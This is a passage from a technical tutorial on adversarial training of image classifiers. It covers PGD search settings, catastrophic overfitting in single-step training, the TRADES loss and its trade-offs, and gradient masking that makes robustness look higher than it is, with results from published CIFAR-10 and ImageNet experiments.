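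For the L∞ norm, the search replaces the normalised gradient with the gradient's signs, so every input value moves by the same amount α. The projection then limits each value's change to ε separately. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) gives the cosine of the angle between the gradient and sign directions as ‖g‖₁/(‖g‖₂√d), where d is the number of input values. For w = (3, 4) it is 0.99, so the directions nearly coincide. If a single value out of CIFAR-10's 3,072 carries the whole gradient, the cosine is 0.018. The L2 attack then changes only that value, while the sign step can change the others too without changing that one any less. The sign step also flips abruptly when a gradient entry passes through zero, whereas the L2 step changes smoothly as long as the gradient has a nonzero entry.

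### Step sizes and cost

The steps must be long enough in total to reach the edge of the ball. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and on MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01 at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The CIFAR-10 step is a quarter of the budget, which would be 0.125 at an L2 budget of 0.5. Seven steps of that size are a reasonable starting point for tuning.

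The best step size depends on the starting point. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so a uniformly random start is almost ε from the centre, in a nearly useless direction. In the linear example, seven steps of ε/4 from such a start reach a score of 0.68, while four steps of the same size from the centre reach the exact minimum of 0.5. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a similar effect in two-step L∞ training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With steps of ε/2, robust accuracy against 50-step PGD with ten restarts was 48.4% without a random start and 45.1% with one. Doubling the step size after a random start raised accuracy to 48.1%.

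Each step of the search needs one forward and one backward pass, and the weight update needs another pair. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or eight times as much for seven steps and 41 times as much for the 40 steps Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. They saw no benefit in restarting the search within a batch, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

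Cutting the search short saves time, but it may lower robustness while raising clean accuracy. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tested a rule that ends the attack early and allows more steps later in training. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to about 86.5% with two of the schedules. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than one point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%, so testing only with PGD would have understated the loss in robustness.

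During the attack, batch normalisation can use either the current batch's statistics or stored averages. Pang and colleagues found, again for L∞, that stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six architectures and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

### What the search should maximise

Cross-entropy is a convenient substitute for classification error, and minimising it is sound because a low loss implies a correct answer. Maximising it is less sound, because a higher loss does not necessarily mean a wrong one. Suppose one perturbation gives three classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with the correct class first, and another gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The first has the higher loss, 1.08 compared with 0.80, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose it, even though only the second causes an error.

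*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker and the network different objectives. For each wrong class, the attack searches for the perturbation that most increases that class's logit relative to the correct one. The network then minimises cross-entropy on the image with the most successful of these perturbations. The two objectives agree when there are two classes. With ten classes, the method needs nine searches per image if it tries every wrong class. The paper's training curves for CIFAR-10 show no late decline in robust accuracy, a problem with ordinary PGD training that a later section covers.

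### The first results

Mądry and colleagues trained all their networks in L∞ balls and used L2 only for testing. Their MNIST network had 98.8% clean accuracy. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy was 93.2% against one run of 40-step PGD and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their wide network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. A narrower network lost more clean accuracy, dropping from 92.7% to 79.4%, and had 43.7% robust accuracy. Very small MNIST networks learned only to predict the same class for every image.

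In the L2 tests, the MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under PGD even at a budget of 4.5, where Mądry and colleagues thought the changes could confuse a person. This result is suspect because it may reflect gradient masking. When they inspected the network, they found that its first layer had learned thresholds that ignore any pixel below a certain value. Such a pixel has no gradient, so PGD has no information that raising it further would help. The thresholds do protect against small L∞ changes, but an L2 attacker can put enough of the budget into a few pixels to cross them.

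Training in L2 balls came into wide use with later work, including the MadryLab networks in the previous section.

### Single-step training and its collapse

The simplest inner search takes a single step of the full length: δ = εg/‖g‖ for L2, or ε times the signs of g for L∞, where g is the gradient of the loss at x. Training then takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Mehouachi and Jabari show that at an optimal perturbation on the edge of an L2 ball, δ points in the same direction as the gradient at x + δ. Repeatedly applying the L2 formula, with the gradient recomputed at x + δ each time, converges to such a point if 2ε times the curvature of the loss is less than the length of its gradient. The first step is therefore almost right when ε is small or the loss is nearly linear around x.

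Training can destroy that flatness. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on single-step L∞ perturbations of 8/255. The network classified 95.1% of such examples correctly, compared with 90.3% of clean images, but its accuracy under PGD was zero. Wong and colleagues later named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse during training of a ResNet-18 with the same L∞ budget. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Within one epoch, the average cosine similarity between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Training had curved the loss surface so that the gradient at x pointed to a harmless point. Rony and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with describing this kind of degenerate solution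 earlier.

The same collapse can happen in a small, shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it in one with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found that a collapsed network withstands single steps of some lengths but not others. After L∞ training at 8/255, accuracy stayed high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, even though the shorter step lies well inside the ball.

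Most of this evidence comes from L∞ training, but the collapse appears to depend on the perturbation's L2 length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, not by adding variety as it had seemed. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, with training stopped before any collapse, a full single step gave 36.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for a random start and 45.4% for a shorter step of 7/255 without randomness. A full L∞ step at 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so single-step L2 training should be safer.

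The few direct L2 tests fit this explanation. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with single L2 steps of 32/255 and saw no collapse, although L∞ training at 8/255 collapsed. But 32/255 is only about 0.125, a quarter of the usual L2 budget, so the comparison is more a test of perturbation size than of the norm. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports a collapse under single-step L2 training on CIFAR-10 photographs with added patterns that reveal the class. Training at a budget of 1.5 collapsed once the patterns were strong enough, but training at 1.0 did not. Neither experiment establishes whether single-step L2 training collapses on unmodified photographs at 0.5 or 1.0, so anyone who uses it should run PGD on a few hundred held-out images after every epoch.

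### Cheaper searches that hold up

One remedy is to take a second step. Another is GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, which penalises changes in the gradient's direction between an image and a random nearby point. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, both as percentages. Compute is counted in passes, relative to ordinary training. GradAlign's compute figure follows from their measurement that it takes three times as long as single-step training.

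| Search during training | Approximate cost | L∞ 8/255 | L∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 85.2 / 0.0 | 73.8 / 0.0 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 84.3 / 45.1 | 72.2 / 0.0 |
| One step with GradAlign | 6 | 81.0 / 47.6 | 58.5 / 28.9 |
| Two steps | 3 | 82.2 / 48.4 | 68.7 / 9.9 |
| Ten steps | 11 | 81.9 / 50.0 | 60.3 / 33.2 |

At 8/255, two-step training takes less compute than GradAlign, produces slightly more robust networks, and comes within two points of the robustness of ten-step training. At 16/255, two-step training collapsed in some runs. Perturbations at 16/255 can have an L2 length of up to 3.5, so two or three steps seem like a sensible way to save compute at an L2 budget of 0.5, though these experiments didn't test that.

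*Make Some Noise* (2022) adds more noise before the single step, which also takes little compute. In an experiment at an L∞ budget of 6/255, its method had 31.0% robust accuracy, while plain single-step training had 0%.

Collapse can also be unpredictable. On ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain single-step training avoided collapse, with 20.6% robust accuracy, while training with a random start collapsed to 0.1%. Mehouachi and Jabari report the opposite for the same architecture and budget: 0.08% without a random start and 16.5% with one. However, they used networks pretrained on ImageNet, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran each experiment only once.

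Recent methods adjust the single step during training. Mehouachi and Jabari vary the norm between L2 and L∞ for each image. They use the ratio (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)² to measure how many of the d input values carry the gradient g. The ratio runs from 1 to d, and the method moves towards the L2 step when the gradient is concentrated in a few values. Training takes 2% longer than with plain L∞ steps. With a noisy start and an extra consistency term, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best single-step methods. It offers little to someone training for L2 robustness, because the L2 step is already its most cautious setting.

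SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adapts the step size. It draws a random step size for each input value, up to a limit of α₀/(1 − v), which is itself capped at a fixed value. Here v measures how closely the gradient after the step follows the direction of the step. The limit falls from ten times α₀ at v = 0.9 to α₀ at v = 0, so the steps shrink when the loss surface starts to bend. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented collapse on every dataset and architecture they tried, with the same settings throughout.

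The same gradients give an early warning. Teymourian and colleagues compute the cosine between the input gradient used for the attack and the one that backpropagation produces at the perturbed input during the weight update. In one L∞ run, this cosine began to drop about 50 batches before the single-step and PGD accuracies visibly diverged. The check adds almost no computation, and it applies directly to single-step L2 training, which produces the same two gradients.

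Another option, which works for any norm, is to train on fewer images. In *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021) attack the whole training set every few epochs and pick a weighted subset whose combined gradient approximates that of the full set. They train only on this subset until the next selection. This made training two to three times faster, with slightly lower clean and robust accuracy. For seven-step L2 training, the same speedup would reduce computation from eight times that of ordinary training to about three or four times.

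### One budget for every example

At ε = 1, the worst perturbation in the linear example moves the input to (0, −0.5), beyond the decision boundary, and training uses that point with the label +1. One update with a learning rate of 1, again keeping b at zero, changes w from (3, 4) to (3, 3.560). The worst-case loss falls from 2.127 to 1.942, and the margin grows from 0.600 to 0.616. But the clean input's score drops from 3.0 to 2.87, whereas the update at ε = 0.5 raised it to 3.06, and its loss rises from 0.049 to 0.055.

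This loss of confidence is harmless for a single example, but in a full dataset an example of the other class may lie close to (0, −0.5), and its gradient then pulls the boundary the other way. These pulls differ in strength because the size of each example's gradient depends on the probability of the wrong class at the perturbed input. In the linear example, that probability is 0.05 without an attack, 0.38 at ε = 0.5 and 0.88 at ε = 1. A large budget therefore gives the most weight to examples whose margins are smaller than ε, some of which the network can't make robust.

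Mixing in the clean loss has a limited effect. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial losses, whereas Mądry and colleagues replaced the clean examples with adversarial ones. With an equal mixture at ε = 1, the clean score in the linear example still falls, to 2.94. The clean gradient is only about a fourteenth as long as the adversarial one, because the classifier already classifies the clean input correctly with high confidence. The clean term mainly affects inputs that the network misclassifies or nearly misclassifies without an attack.

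Pure worst-case training also limits the loss on clean inputs, because each unmodified input lies in the ball and its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. But the objective has no separate weight for clean accuracy. Raising clean accuracy with the same network and data therefore requires a smaller ε, which weakens the protection of every example, including those that could have been robust at the larger radius.

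## Penalising predictions that change: TRADES

Unlike worst-case training, TRADES has an adjustable weight β on a penalty for predictions that change within the ball. Zhang and colleagues derived the penalty from the split of the robust error mentioned in the first section.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues call the share of inputs that are wrong without any attack the natural error, and the share that are right but lie within ε of the boundary the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so

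robust error = natural error + boundary error.

In MadryLab's CIFAR-10 results from the second section, adversarial training lowers boundary error but raises natural error. Under PGD at an L2 test budget of 0.5, the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 has a natural error of 4.7% and a boundary error of 95.2%. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.5 changes these to 9.2% and 20.7%, and training at 1.0 changes them to 18.4% and 13.0%. Raising the training budget from 0.5 to 1.0 therefore removes 7.7 points of boundary error but adds 9.2 points of natural error, so total error rises.

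### A bound that training can reduce

Gradient descent can't minimise either error directly, because a count of mistakes stays constant under most small changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the counts with a smooth surrogate loss φ. For two classes with labels y = ±1 and a score f(x), the loss is φ(y·f(x)).

The TRADES analysis requires the loss φ to be non-negative, at least 1 at zero, and classification-calibrated. The last condition means that whenever one label is more likely than the other at some input, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best possible score. The hinge, sigmoid and exponential losses qualify. The logistic loss is 0.693 at zero with natural logarithms, so the analysis uses base 2, which makes it 1.

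Under these assumptions, they prove for every data distribution, every score function and every λ > 0 that

robust error − lowest possible natural error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess loss) + E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ].

The excess loss is the amount by which the classifier's average φ exceeds the lowest average any classifier can reach. The function ψ depends on φ and converts excess loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, ψ is the identity function, so the excess error is at most the excess loss.

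The last term of the bound is at least as large as the boundary error. If the boundary passes within ε of x, some x′ in the ball has a score that is zero or has the opposite sign to f(x). The product f(x)·f(x′) is then zero or negative, so each of the four losses is at least 1. Every input near the boundary therefore adds at least 1 to the sum, and no other input adds a negative amount. This argument doesn't use the label y, so the penalty can compare two predictions without it.

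Zhang and colleagues call the bound tight only in a worst-case sense. For any gap between robust error and lowest natural error, they construct a distribution, a score function and a λ for which the two sides of the bound are almost equal, provided φ approaches zero for large positive scores. The distribution has two points, and the classifier assigns every input the same label, so it has no decision boundary. The penalty vanishes as λ shrinks. The result therefore rules out a tighter bound of this form that holds for every distribution, but it gives no reason to think that the penalty is close to the boundary error of a real network.

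The bound can be far off for individual inputs. The linear classifier from the first section has a score of 3 at x and −2 at the worst point for ε = 1. With λ = 1 and the base-2 logistic loss, the penalty is 8.66, although one input can count as only one error. Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound on a network that separates the MNIST digits 1 and 3, with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. The two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007, which they describe as very small, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error.

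### The loss used in practice

For training with many classes, Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ and let the weight on the penalty make up for it. With p(x) for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, the usual form of the loss for one example is

−log p_y(x) + β · max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one list of probabilities q is from another list p:

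KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i),

where the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. In the linear example at ε = 0.5, the probabilities of the two classes change from (0.953, 0.047) to (0.622, 0.378). The divergence is

0.953 × log(0.953/0.622) + 0.047 × log(0.047/0.378) = 0.405 − 0.098 = 0.307.

The clean loss is 0.049, so with β = 6 the total is 0.049 + 6 × 0.307 = 1.89. Reversing the two lists would change the divergence from 0.307 to 0.518. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, so anyone comparing two implementations should check which order each uses.

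The paper uses cross-entropy in place of the KL divergence in the penalty. The two differ by the entropy of p(x), which does not depend on δ, so the worst perturbation is the same. But the weight updates differ, because the cross-entropy version also rewards confident predictions on clean inputs.

The notation for the weight is a common source of mistakes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues divide the penalty by λ in the paper but multiply it by β in the official code, so β = 1/λ. *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses λ for the multiplier, so "λ = 6" can mean β = 6 or β = 1/6.

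With two classes, there is an exact relation between TRADES and worst-case training. If a perturbation lowers the score by s, and the network gives the correct class a probability of p on the clean input, then

loss at the perturbed input = clean loss + KL + (1 − p)·s.

In the example, this is 0.474 = 0.049 + 0.307 + 0.119. Wu and colleagues prove the resulting inequality, that for two classes the TRADES loss with β = 1 never exceeds the worst-case loss. The difference between the two losses is small when the network is confident and correct. When it is confident and wrong, p is close to zero and most of the worst-case loss comes from the clean loss and the final term, which TRADES does not multiply by β. The penalty then mostly keeps a wrong prediction from changing. MART and other modified losses address this weakness.

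### Searching for the largest change

The inner problem is to find the perturbation that changes the prediction most. PGD can't start at x, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has an L2 length of about 0.055, which is about a ninth of a budget of 0.5.

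The penalty gives little robustness without the adversarial search. Zhang and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that penalises changes in prediction under random Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had 94.6% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

To train for L2 robustness, the program needs the following changes to the PGD loop in the previous section:

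1. Compute p(x) once and hold it fixed throughout the search.
2. Start from a small random perturbation, and follow the gradient of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) instead of the gradient of the cross-entropy.
3. Update the weights using the clean loss plus β times the KL divergence.

Dividing the gradient by its norm, as that loop does, is essential here because the gradient starts close to zero. The published algorithm is for L∞, but the official code also has an "l_2" distance setting. Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of 0.007 for their L∞ budget of 0.031, and the same proportion gives steps of about 0.11 for an L2 budget of 0.5. The weight update processes both the clean and the perturbed image, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 2 times as much computation as ordinary training.

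Because the search ignores the label, it can settle on a weaker perturbation, as the linear example shows. If the starting noise raises the score slightly, every later step raises it further, because that also moves the prediction away from p(x). At ε = 0.5 the search then ends at a score of 5.5, where the KL divergence is 0.074, instead of the 0.307 it would reach by lowering the score. This happens for half of all random starts. Deep networks with many classes offer more directions, so the share of such starts may be quite different. Running the search from two starting points on a sample of training images is an easy way to check.

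### What changing β does

Training can reduce the penalty by moving the prediction at x + δ towards the prediction at x, or by moving the prediction at x towards the one at x + δ. Only the first makes the network more robust without making it less sure of the clean input.

Both effects appear in a single update of the linear classifier at ε = 0.5, with a learning rate of 1 and b fixed at zero. The margin grows from 0.600 to 0.605 with β = 1, and to 0.623 with β = 6. The clean score stays close to 3.0 in both cases. At β = 6, the penalty's effect in lowering the clean score is 14 times as strong as the clean loss's effect in raising it, and only the improvement at the perturbed point offsets this. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, treat the clean prediction in the penalty as a constant because they found that this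 made training more stable. In the example, this raises the clean score to 3.32 and the margin to 0.631.

The two terms remain in conflict only when the margin can't exceed the budget. Suppose training can rescale w but not rotate it, which leaves the margin at 0.6. At ε = 0.5, large enough weights bring both the clean loss and the penalty close to zero. At ε = 1, larger weights make the penalty grow without limit, so the best solution balances the penalty against the clean loss. The classifier then gives the correct class a probability of 0.64 on the clean input with β = 1, and 0.53 with β = 6, which is only slightly better than chance.

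On real data, the same compromise lowers clean accuracy. The table combines three sweeps of β on CIFAR-10, all with L∞ budgets of about 8/255. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, *SOAR* (2020) reports results for a smaller ResNet, and Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, as percentages.

| β | Zhang and colleagues, 20-step PGD | *SOAR*, 20-step PGD | Wu and colleagues, AutoAttack |
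|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 / 26.5 | 84.6 / 16.5 | – |
| 1 | 87.0 / 44.7 | 83.7 / 35.3 | – |
| 3 | 83.8 / 49.7 | 80.2 / 42.5 | 83.6 / 46.9 |
| 5 | 81.7 / 50.6 | 78.4 / 44.4 | – |
| 6 | – | – | 81.5 / 48.0 |
| 9 | – | 75.6 / 45.4 | 79.4 / 48.5 |
| 15 | – | 72.8 / 44.8 | 76.6 / 48.4 |
| 21 | – | – | 75.0 / 47.6 |

The first increases in β gain the most robust accuracy relative to the clean accuracy lost. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. Robust accuracy peaks at β = 9 in both of the longer sweeps, and larger values lower clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.1, the trade-off is much milder. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 lifts robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowers clean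 accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

### TRADES compared with worst-case training

Zhang and colleagues' best-known result is for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. With β = 6, it had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. With β = 1, the figures were 88.6% and 49.1%, both higher than Mądry and colleagues'. Later attacks reduced the β = 6 network's lead. The official code page lists its robust accuracy as 53.1% under AutoAttack and 52.9% under the strongest attack submitted.

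Different training settings may explain part of the remaining gap. When Wu and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with both losses, clean accuracy was 83.6% in each case, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.8% with worst-case training and 46.9% with TRADES (β = 3). This difference of about one point is probably a better estimate of what the loss itself contributes.

The evidence for L2 is weaker. A TRADES entry won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which scored almost 2,000 submissions by the average L2 length of the perturbations needed to make them misclassify images. The entry beat the runner-up by 11.4% on small ImageNet-style photographs in 200 classes. But the entries differed in more than their losses, so the margin may not be due to TRADES alone, and the attackers could see only the predicted labels.

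Wang, Ding and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 3.0. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and tested them with two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

| Network and loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer, worst-case training | 71.0 | 39.3 |
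| Smaller transformer, TRADES | 67.8 | 39.7 |
| Larger transformer, worst-case training | 73.9 | 43.5 |
| Larger transformer, TRADES | 77.1 | 41.5 |
| Larger transformer with flatness penalty, worst-case training | 74.2 | 47.0 |
| Larger transformer with flatness penalty, TRADES, β = 1 | 77.1 | 45.2 |
| Larger transformer with flatness penalty, TRADES, β = 6 | 68.9 | 47.3 |

They added the flatness penalty themselves, to discourage sharp curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. With this penalty, raising β from 1 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 8.2 points and increases robust accuracy by 2.1 points. Linear interpolation between those two results gives about 45.9% robust accuracy at the clean accuracy of worst-case training, which reached 47.0% robust accuracy. So TRADES has no clear advantage here, although it lets the trainer choose a network with higher clean accuracy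 at the same ε.

Two values of β are too few to find the best range for L2, which may differ from the range of 1 to 10 that Zhang and colleagues recommend. A sensible plan for a new L2 problem is to train at β = 1, 3 and 6 and compare the results with a network from worst-case training at the same budget.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Zhang and colleagues named TRADES after the trade-off they saw between accuracy and robustness, which they illustrate with a simple distribution. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. A very small β leads to the first classifier, and a very large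 β leads to the second.

The conflict in this example is real, and it arises because the budget is large enough for the true label to change within every ball. This is the problem described in the second section.

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proposed a subtler example, in which one strong feature usually equals the label and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it. For instance, the strong feature could equal the label 95% of the time, and 900 weak features could each have unit variance and a mean of +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label. Averaging the weak features then gives 99.9% accuracy, but an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the sign of all their means, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. No classifier in this example can have both accuracy near 99.9% and robustness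 to the attack.

This conflict depends on the norm. The same attack has an L2 length of 0.2 × √900 = 6. The averaging classifier keeps 99.4% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 93.3% at 1.5. At the larger budget, an attacker can always flip the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1. The more accurate classifier is therefore also more robust to L2 attacks.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), including TRADES lead author Hongyang Zhang, argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images do not resemble either example. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212, several times the usual budget of 0.031. The other three datasets they examined were also well separated, except for a few duplicated or very noisy images.

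They then prove that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation up to length r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unperturbed input is at distance zero from its correct class and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation of length at most r changes each distance by at most r, so no other class can become nearer than the correct one.

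The proof works for any norm, but the measurements do not show whether the images are far enough apart in L2. Two images with an L∞ distance of 0.212 have an L2 distance of at least 0.212, but robustness at an L2 budget of 0.5 requires a distance of 1.0. The L2 distances are probably much larger than 0.212, since photographs rarely differ in only one pixel value, but they need measuring.

A more serious limitation is that the proof builds its classifier from the full extent of each class, including images that nobody has collected. The theorem shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but training still has to find it from a finite sample. Yang and colleagues found that TRADES and worst-case training leave large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrows the gap for TRADES. *Intriguing Properties of Robust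 Classification* (2024) gives a formal example, a family of distributions that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple algorithm learns a perfectly accurate linear classifier for these distributions, but the paper argues that learning a robust one takes more data.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how limited data alone can create the conflict. It studies linear regression without noise, where the true function has no natural or robust error. When several functions fit the data, the learner chooses the one with the smallest weights.

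A numerical version of their example has true weights of 1 and 0 on two features that the training data do not cover. The learner sets both weights to zero, so it is wrong about only the first feature. Adding a correctly labelled perturbation that changes both features by the same amount forces the weights to sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first, the error on ordinary inputs rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the added information was correct.

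More data would remove this effect. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues likewise found that the gap in clean error between L∞ worst-case training and ordinary training shrank as the labelled training set grew. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels extra images and a second network trains robustly on both the original and extra images. They prove that this removes the trade-off entirely in their linear model. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, adding 500,000 images raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 84.0% to 89.7% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.4% to 63.1%. Ordinary training without extra images still had higher clean accuracy, at 95.2%.

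The evidence therefore suggests that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in the usual image datasets at the usual L∞ budgets, although current methods still show it. A sweep over β measures how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in robustness with one dataset, network and training method, and more data may reduce that loss.

### Runs that look more robust than they are

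A low β can also produce networks whose robustness PGD overestimates. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 several times, changing only the random seed. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and β = 3. One normal run had 24.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Choosing between them by PGD accuracy would have selected the second network, even though its accuracy under AutoAttack was about half that of the first.

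Most of the difference came from Square Attack, the one member of AutoAttack that does not use gradients. It reduced accuracy to 12.2% in the bad run, far below the accuracy under PGD. An attack that uses less information should not do better than PGD, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network was masking its gradients.

A run counted as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

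| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 prevented the problem at β = 3 but not at β = 1. Reducing the rate during training did not help at β = 1 either: all three runs failed, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. The problem was rarer on CIFAR-10, where one run in six failed at β = 1 and none failed at higher values of β.

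To diagnose the failure, Li and colleagues measured how much further the loss could still rise, judging by the gradient at the point where the attack stopped. For an L2 ball, this quantity is

ε‖g‖₂ − δ·g,

where δ is the final perturbation and g is the gradient of the loss at x + δ. It is zero when δ has length ε and points along g, as at the worst point in the linear example. In normal runs it stayed low. In unstable runs it jumped within one epoch, while PGD accuracy changed only slightly, so the attack was no longer reaching a maximum.

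At the same time, the weight gradient of the KL term spiked, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed steady. In some epochs the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones. Li and colleagues infer that the network had learned to defeat the particular search used in training, much as in the collapse of single-step training in the previous section. The search ignores the label, which helps explain the higher accuracy on perturbed images, because the largest change in prediction on a misclassified image may well lead to the correct class.

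They also point to adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that penalised differences between logits. Researchers abandoned it because it masked gradients. Zhang and colleagues had argued that TRADES was fundamentally different because its penalty follows from their bound. But the bound assumes that the search finds the true maximum, and masked gradients prevent the search from finding it.

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that TRADES converged on randomly labelled training images while PGD adversarial training did not, and that TRADES had more stable gradients. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite appearing to be its opposite, because a loss can be easy to minimise without making the network robust.

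Some unstable runs recovered without intervention after a difficult batch caused a large weight update. Li and colleagues based a remedy on this. After each epoch, they compute the measure above on the validation images. If it exceeds a threshold, they reject that epoch's network and add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On seeds that had been unstable, the remedy raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, matching the normal runs, and reduced clean accuracy from 54.2% to 52.9%.

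All these experiments used L∞ budgets, so the failure rates may not carry over to L2. The risk still matters for the ImageNet results above, where β = 1 gave the most attractive balance. Wang, Ding and colleagues tested those networks only with gradient-based attacks, which can't rule out masking. Anyone who trains with a low β to keep clean accuracy should track the L2 version of the measure after every epoch and run Square Attack on a few hundred held-out images before choosing a network.

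## Changing which examples carry the penalty

TRADES multiplies its penalty by the same β for every example, which can do harm when the network is wrong. Suppose the correct label in the linear example is −1, so the classifier is confidently wrong. At ε = 0.5, the perturbation that changes the prediction most still lowers the score from 3.0 to 0.5. This now moves the prediction towards the correct answer, but the penalty pushes the score back up. At β = 6, that push is about twice as strong as the clean loss's push in the right direction.

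Several later losses change how much weight each example gets or how the penalty acts on it. Almost all the evidence for them comes from L∞ training. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracies in this section are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, and they do not predict accuracy at any L2 budget.

### MART: more weight on mistakes

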